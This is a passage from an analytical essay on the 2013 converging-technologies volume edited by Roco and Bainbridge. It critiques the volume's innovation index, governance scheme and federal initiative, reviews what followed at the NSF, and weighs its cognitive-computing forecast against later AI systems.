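Phases A and B make up convergence, and C and D make up divergence. The outcomes of one cycle can start another. Once many people carry phones, for instance, engineers can combine them with medical sensors, which may lead to new treatments.

The smartphone is the panel's best example of convergence. Chapter 4 put mobile phone sales at 1.6 to 1.8 billion a year and said that more than 70 per cent of people owned one. But the panel wanted governments to manage convergence deliberately, and the smartphone came about largely without such management. The executive summary introduces the phone among examples of "coincidental" convergence and notes that people had scarcely imagined most of the apps ten years earlier, which is a reason to doubt that planners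 could have foreseen them.

The model was drawn from a success, but it also needs to explain failures. Many combinations of technologies never become a popular product, and the four phases offer no way to predict which will. The panel found the same cycle in the history of ideas, the growth of industries and everyday decisions. The model is so broad that almost any invention can be made to fit it, because every new device combines older parts and most successful ones find further uses.

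The panel also related the cycle to the brain, suggesting that the left hemisphere may be better at convergence and the right at divergence. It conceded that the hemispheres differ only modestly in function, so the comparison adds little support for the cycle.

### Vision-inspired basic research

The panel's proposal for basic research builds on *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a 1997 book by the political scientist Donald Stokes. Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it is guided by practical use. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison sought useful products. Louis Pasteur had both aims, studying microbes to learn how they live and to prevent disease and spoilage.

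Roco and colleagues added a box beyond Pasteur's for basic research aimed at uses that do not yet exist. Such research must meet both of Stokes's tests, and it must also lead to uses beyond known applications and explore entirely new ideas. A study of how nerves respond to electrodes, done to improve cochlear implants, would belong in Pasteur's box. The same study would count as vision-inspired if its purpose were to create the "GULP sense" for absorbing books described in the first NBIC report.

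Planners choose such research by using forecasts, early signs of change and scenarios to agree on a long-term vision, then working backwards to the steps that would lead there. Roco and his co-authors said they used this approach for two reports on nanotechnology research, in 1999 and 2011.

The category describes something real, since agencies do fund work towards distant uses, but it is hard to decide which research belongs in it. Stokes's questions concern motives, which a scientist can state in a grant proposal, whereas it may take decades to learn whether research leads to a new use or proves transformative. Pasteur's box can also include research aimed at distant uses, so the new box mostly marks how distant those uses are.

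The volume also assigns each kind of research to a phase: Bohr's to the creative phase, Pasteur's to integration, and vision-inspired research to the two phases of divergence. This order is odd, because one would expect a vision that is supposed to guide the work to come at the start. Cynthia Selin of Arizona State University, a contributor to the same chapter, was more cautious about the future. She wrote that nobody can predict where emerging technologies will go, and recommended using scenarios to rehearse several possible futures. Working backwards from one agreed vision loses some of the benefit of considering several.

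### The innovation index

The volume's one mathematical claim is an index of the rate of innovation, *I*. It depends on three quantities:

- *S* is the size of the convergence domain, described as the number of disciplines or application areas that supply information.
- *O* is the size of the outcome.
- *T* is the length of a full cycle, from phase A to phase D.

Roco and his co-authors assumed that innovation is proportional to each of four factors. These are the size of the domain, *S*; the speed at which information moves through it, *S/t*, where *t* is the time an exchange takes; the speed of the cycle, 1/*T*; and the spread of its results, *O/T*. Multiplying them gives:

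*I* ~ *k* × *S* × (*S/t*) × (1/*T*) × (*O/T*) = *kS*²*O*/(*tT*²)

The authors then assumed that *t* rises and falls in proportion to *T*, because both describe the same spiral in their diagram of innovation. Replacing *t* with *T* and adjusting the constant gives the final form:

*I* ~ *k′S*²*O*/*T*³

Suppose a programme draws on five disciplines and takes six years to complete a cycle. If it expands to ten disciplines and nothing else changes, the index becomes four times as large. If it instead shortens the cycle to three years, the index becomes eight times as large. With both changes, it becomes 32 times as large.

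These gains are large, but the authors call the relationship "qualitative", and chapter 4 gives no data for calculating it. The formula has no units and no value for its constant. *S* is the number of areas that a spiral crosses in a drawing, which depends on how finely one divides science. Counting biochemistry as two disciplines instead of one could by itself change the index fourfold. Elsewhere, the chapter suggests measuring the results of convergence by patents, jobs, economic growth or new industries, but it does not specify which one *O* represents.

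A more serious problem is that the derivation counts the speed of the cycle more than once. If a cycle produces a certain outcome in a certain time, then *O/T* is already a rate of innovation. The formula multiplies this rate by 1/*T* and then by the speed of information, which the derivation also ties to *T*. The cube comes from these assumptions and not from observation.

The authors saw support in two well-known laws. Metcalfe's law holds that the value of a network grows as the square of its number of users, because the number of possible links grows at about that rate. Ten computers can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, a little over four times as many. But a possible link between two disciplines may not be useful, and researchers in two fields may need years to understand each other. The index also contains *S*² because the authors put *S* into two of its factors, so the resemblance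 to Metcalfe's law does not confirm the index.

Moore's law fits less well. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is exponential growth over time. The index has no term for the passing of time, so if *S*, *O* and *T* stay the same, the rate of innovation does too. For the rate to double every two years through shorter cycles alone, the cycle would have to shorten by about 21 per cent every two years, and the formula does not explain why it would.

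The chapter does include figures from organisations that practise convergence. Roop Mahajan, for example, reported that research spending at an interdisciplinary institute at Virginia Tech grew tenfold in five years, to more than $80 million a year. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more innovation. To test the index, researchers would need to compare similar programmes with different numbers of disciplines, using one agreed measure of results.

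Such a test would also have to check whether *S* and *T* are independent. Large teams from many fields often take longer to agree on terms and methods, which is why the panel wanted shared languages. If doubling the number of disciplines lengthened a six-year cycle to about nine and a half years, the index would not rise.

The formula rests on a plausible claim, that people innovate more when they exchange ideas widely and quickly. But its exponents go much further than that claim and give speed the most weight. The index doesn't subtract for harm, so a rushed cycle with dangerous results could score higher than a careful one. It therefore doesn't account for Roco's own worry, in 2006, about effects that are hard to control afterwards.

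## The 2013 proposals on governance and global challenges, and what came of them

The innovation index does not account for harm, so in the 2013 volume preventing harm is a task for governance, the subject of the tenth and last chapter. The volume also proposed research on global problems and a federal initiative to support that research. By 2020 the United States had still not created the office meant to lead the initiative, although the word "convergence" had come into wide use at the NSF.

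### Four functions of governance

Roco had worked out the chapter's main scheme several years earlier. In *Possibilities for global governance of converging technologies*, Roco (2007) described governance as a move away from detailed top-down rules. Governments would instead set the conditions under which firms, scientists and the public regulate much of their own behaviour. He gave governance four functions, which Roco, Rejeski and colleagues (2013) used again in *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Converging Technologies*, chapter 10 of the volume. Bainbridge was a corresponding editor of the chapter but not one of its 12 authors.

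| Function | What it requires | US example in chapter 10 | Roco's warning in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | Investment and training that aim at large gains in the economy, health and quality of life | An NSF programme training students across disciplines | On its own, it may put people at risk |
| Responsible | Attention to health, safety, the environment, ethics and fairness | The Nanotechnology R&D Act of 2003, with its guidance on health and safety | On its own, it may restrict too much and delay benefits |
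| Inclusive | A part for every agency and everyone with a stake | Partnerships among 27 federal agencies | Without it, development may slow down |
| Visionary | Long-term planning and policies that adapt | Ten-year vision statements for nanotechnology | Without it, future generations may lose out |

The scheme works well as a checklist because an agency can use it to see which job it is neglecting. It is less helpful when two functions conflict, such as when a firm wants to sell a new nanoparticle this year and toxicologists ask for two more years of tests. Roco called for balance, but the scheme gives an official no way to decide between them.

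The example of inclusion is weak, since 27 agencies can cooperate closely without hearing from anyone outside government. Roco wanted everyone affected to have a part, but he was less patient with some critics. In 2007 he complained that one European working group and the Dutch justice department had played down the scientific content of the first NBIC report and connected it to political positions at home. He presumably meant Nordmann's group, whose report he and Bainbridge had earlier listed as progress. Roco wanted to separate "fact-based governance" from "ideology-based policies", but the group had treated the choice of a goal as political, and better facts do not settle that choice.

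Roco also proposed an international forum on governance. He feared that countries racing for economic advantage would skip precautions, and that an accident in one of them could turn the public against the technology everywhere. The 2013 panel also proposed an international network, but to advance the methods and uses of convergence rather than to restrain competition between countries.

### The risks in chapter 10

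Roco and colleagues saw three risks in converging technologies. The technologies are more complex and uncertain than older ones, and people have more mixed feelings about them. Their effects spread widely because scientific, industrial and social systems depend on one another. Their social effects also matter more, and nobody can fully know them when a product is released. The smartphone, the volume's main example of success, fits all three. Banking and transport came to rely on it within a few years, and researchers still disagree about how it has affected teenagers.

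The chapter therefore argued for studying social effects during research and development rather than afterwards. It attributed the lasting resistance to genetically modified food partly to a failure to address public concerns when the food first went on sale in 1996.

They also borrowed a scheme from the International Risk Governance Council, an independent body that advises on managing risk. It matches the method to the kind of problem:

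- Simple risks need only ordinary statistics. A well-studied toxic dust is an example.
- Complex risks have many interacting causes, so experts have to model them and argue over the evidence.
- Uncertain risks lack the data for a reliable model, so decision-makers must weigh the danger of too much caution against that of too little.
- Ambiguous risks involve disagreement about values. People may agree on what a brain implant does and still disagree about whether healthy people should have one, so the public has to take part.

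The chapter criticised the older view that the public needed to be involved only when a technology might do unusual harm. It gave a reason for involving the public that does not depend on the size of the danger.

They were less demanding about enforcement. They rated the prospects for regulation and legislation as "low" in all the fields concerned, and recommended voluntary measures where rules did not yet exist. Voluntary measures work poorly against effects that appear only after a product's release, because the firm that profits from the product largely decides whether to withdraw it.

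### Global problems join the agenda

The 2002 report had proposed to meet its social aims mostly by improving individual performance. In the overview of the 2013 volume, Roco and his three co-editors proposed research programmes specifically for global problems.

The most specific programme combined water, energy and materials. Engineers would get several products at once from wastewater, seawater and brine. A plant might produce clean water, generate power from the difference in salt content between two streams, recover nitrogen and phosphorus for fertiliser, and extract metals such as lithium and uranium. The idea is attractive because the cost of pumping and filtering could be spread across several products. However, a litre of seawater holds only about 0.2 milligrams of lithium, so a plant would have to process some 5,000 tonnes to get a kilogram, even if it recovered all the lithium.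 Concentrated brines are more promising. The editors did not estimate costs.

For cities, they proposed cheaper and more resilient housing, local energy and water systems, and better transport, food supply and healthcare. Sensors and software would help a megacity save energy and recover from disasters or terrorist attacks. On climate, they hoped converging technologies would reduce fossil fuel use and remove carbon from the air. They also thought that failing to live sustainably could threaten world peace, because economic crises might bring undemocratic forces to power.

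The panel wanted an "Earth monitoring center" to follow all this, where climate scientists, economists, political scientists and many others would explore shared data and compare policies. Its remit included global catastrophic and existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end its future. The overview lists these risks as a single item, next to megacities and material resources. The editors did not say which dangers they meant, whether the centre would examine converging technologies as a possible source, or who would have to act on a warning. A monitoring centre cannot make governments agree on fishing quotas, for example, even if it shows them that fish stocks are collapsing.

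The editors kept their old goals alongside the new ones. They list both sustainable Earth systems and "increasing human potential", which includes brain-to-brain communication, as national priorities.

### Information technology and its social effects

The editors observed that researchers in biotechnology and nanotechnology, unlike most in information technology, had traditionally accepted formal responsibility for the ethical, legal and social implications of their work. They wanted researchers in every converging field to accept the same responsibility.

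This admission was important partly because Bainbridge worked in the NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems. Most of the volume's own proposals also involve information technology. The editors imagined portable sensors that would send data to their owners and to a global pool, and schools that might automatically monitor what each student understood. They asked for privacy protection in schools, but a general duty needs a means of enforcement. A funder could reserve part of each programme's budget for studying social effects, as the Human Genome Project did, or require a review before releasing the next payment, but the overview proposes neither for information technology.

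### Two ways to involve the public

The editors wanted more public involvement but worried about basing decisions on "popular illusions or myths" spread by the mass media. They offered two proposals, which also appear in chapter 10:

- Online polls would track the public's changing values and identify its goals. Experts would then work out how to reach them.
- In each technical area, citizens would choose professionals, such as academics or business leaders, to represent them in deliberations. They could read the candidates' blogs or take advice from people they trusted in their own community.

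Polling gives some protection against illusions, because nobody has to vote on how a reactor or a vaccine works. But goals depend partly on beliefs about facts. Someone who wrongly thinks an approved food is poisonous will want it banned, and a poll will record that wish as a value. Choosing the means also involves values. If the public asks for clean electricity, experts still have to choose between nuclear plants and wind farms, which impose different burdens on different people.

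Choosing representatives has the advantage that citizens need to judge only whom to trust. But blogs and local opinion leaders can spread myths as easily as newspapers can, so citizens may end up with false beliefs about the candidates instead of the technology. A business leader might also have a financial interest in the decision, and the proposal includes no rule about that.

Neither proposal gives citizens a chance to question experts, hear opposing evidence and change their minds. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, described in Chapter 10, had done more of this. It had engaged members of the public on a national scale and brought social scientists into laboratories. Building on that work would have answered the editors' worry better than a poll or an election of experts.

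The study's own outreach was more modest. The Wilson Center interviewed 13 specialists on video, most of them scientists and engineers, and asked them to explain convergence to a wider audience. Such explanations are useful, but they give the public no part in choosing a programme's goals.

### The proposed federal initiative

The panel's main recommendation was a US initiative for CKTS, with five modes of support:

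- Centres would study how convergence works, develop new courses, and bring biologists, doctors and engineers together.
- Technology platforms would work on large problems, including clean water, sustainable cities, brain mapping and cognitive computing.
- Programmes would connect databases, ranging from data on the brain to data on the whole Earth, and improve the management of risk.
- Organisations would track changes in human potential, improve decision analysis and support citizen science, in which volunteers contribute to research.
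- Government coordination would cover health, the Earth's systems, ethics and public participation, and would include a Federal Convergence Office.

The office would set a vision, plan investment, evaluate results and coordinate existing programmes such as the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It would also revise regulations to encourage innovation. These jobs can conflict, because an office that exists to promote convergence has a reason to evaluate it favourably. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two roles in 1974. The editors called for neutral observatories and unbiased assessment, but they put this work under the same heading of government coordination and did not say how it would stay independent.

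The overview has no budget for the initiative. Chapter 10 makes an economic case for this kind of spending, but its figures are weak. The authors compared $4.1 billion of US investment in nanotechnology research with $110 billion in sales of products that used nanotechnology, and called the result an annual return of about 25 times. Sales are not profits, as the authors partly recognised by noting that they had left out operating expenses. Many of the products would also have sold without nanotechnology. The authors concede in the same passage that the broader economic effects of the National Nanotechnology Initiative "elude calculation".

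### What followed

The clearest evidence that the United States had not created the office by 2020 comes from its main advocate, Roco. In *Principles of convergence in nature and society and their application* (2020), he wrote that such an office "has been proposed" and cited the 2013 volume. He listed many separate federal efforts, in areas such as quantum information and advanced manufacturing, but no national CKTS initiative. The panel had expected a "systemic" phase of convergence to begin after 2020, guided partly by organisations set up for the purpose, of which the office was the main one.

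South Korea came closer, and by 2020 it had a Convergence Research Policy Center at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology to help coordinate government decisions. Korean officials and scientists had hosted one of the panel's workshops, and the two sides clearly exchanged ideas. But the 2013 editors reported that Korea was already considering such a body, so their volume does not deserve sole credit for it.

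Brain mapping also went ahead. The editors had recommended it, citing a 2012 article by Paul Alivisatos and other scientists. The groups overlapped, since Alivisatos had edited the 1999 nanotechnology report with Roco. But the government's BRAIN Initiative would be a poor example of the volume's influence, because the proposal came from elsewhere and formal work across agencies began in April 2013, before the volume came out.

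The strongest evidence that the proposals had influence comes from the NSF. According to Roco, about half of the agency's new programme announcements after 2016 used the word "convergence" in the title or abstract. The NSF made "Growing Convergent Research" one of its "Big Ideas" for future investment, and in 2019 it announced a pilot of the Convergence Accelerator, which funds teams to move research quickly towards practical use. Roco wrote that the accelerator originated in one of his principles, about combining resources to speed up change. He was in a position to know as a senior NSF adviser, but he was also describing the success of his own idea.

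Others also promoted convergence. In 2011, Phillip Sharp and Robert Langer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for it in biomedical science, and in 2014 the National Academies, which advise the US government, published a report on uniting the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering. Roco credited that report with winning wider acceptance for convergence among scientists. The NSF's later definition is closer to the Academies' wording than to the 2013 volume's. The NSF and the Academies both refer to forming frameworks to address scientific and societal challenges, whereas the volume refers to "escalating and transformative interaction" that creates added value. The two efforts were not fully separate, since Langer reviewed the 2013 volume. Most likely, Roco and Bainbridge helped make the term familiar inside the agency, and the Academies gave it broader authority.

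The spread of the word is weak evidence that the research itself grew. The 2013 volume put the share of NSF awards joining at least two NBIC fields at about 5 per cent. Roco put it at about 6 per cent for 2019–2020, after adding artificial intelligence to make the list NBICA. The two counts may use different methods, but they show no surge to match the growth in announcements. Roco's account ends in 2020, so it does not show whether the programmes lasted into 2025 and 2026.

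Bainbridge and Roco went on to edit the *Handbook of Science and Technology Convergence* (2016), which contains 75 case studies on subjects including digital government and open-source technology. A large collection can show how widely people apply convergence. To find out whether convergence improves results, researchers would also need to study failures and comparable projects that did not use it.

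In his 2020 article, Roco redefined convergence as a strategy for reaching a shared goal in a system. The volume's five principles had become seven, supported by ten theories, and he applied them to tornadoes, teamwork, personal habits and peace. One list matches the principles to the advice in Stephen Covey's self-help book *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. As the theory became broader, it was harder to imagine evidence against it. Funders can also learn little from principles general enough to describe both storms and good management.

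The article also contains a tension about speed. Roco concluded from the Covid-19 pandemic that science and economics had favoured short-term efficiency and left society with too little resilience, yet he restated the innovation index, which has no term for resilience.

### A forecast about computers

The 2013 editors predicted "cognitive computing", in which machines would recognise context and intent and learn in an uncertain and changing environment, without experts having to program them in "arcane software languages". The editors thought this would probably arrive early in the next decade, though the only successful example they knew of was the human brain.

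They were right about the main point and about the date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 people could ask an AI system in everyday language to write a program, analyse a document or carry out a long task on a computer. The system can often work out what they want from a vague request. Experts still design and train these systems, but users do not need to know a programming language.

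The claim about learning is only partly true. Most of these systems do the bulk of their learning before release. They can look up new information or adapt to it during a conversation, but they do not usually keep retraining themselves as the world changes.

The route was also different from the one the volume favoured. Its editors wanted a new kind of computing and cited research on electronic parts that imitate synapses. In 2015 the federal government went further, issuing a challenge to build a computer as energy-efficient as the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The systems of 2026 use artificial neural networks, an idea loosely based on the brain, but they run on digital chips in data centres that consume far more power. Private companies built most of them, without a CKTS initiative. The volume's most successful forecast came true in information technology. By the editors' account,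 researchers in that field had not generally accepted responsibility for its social effects.
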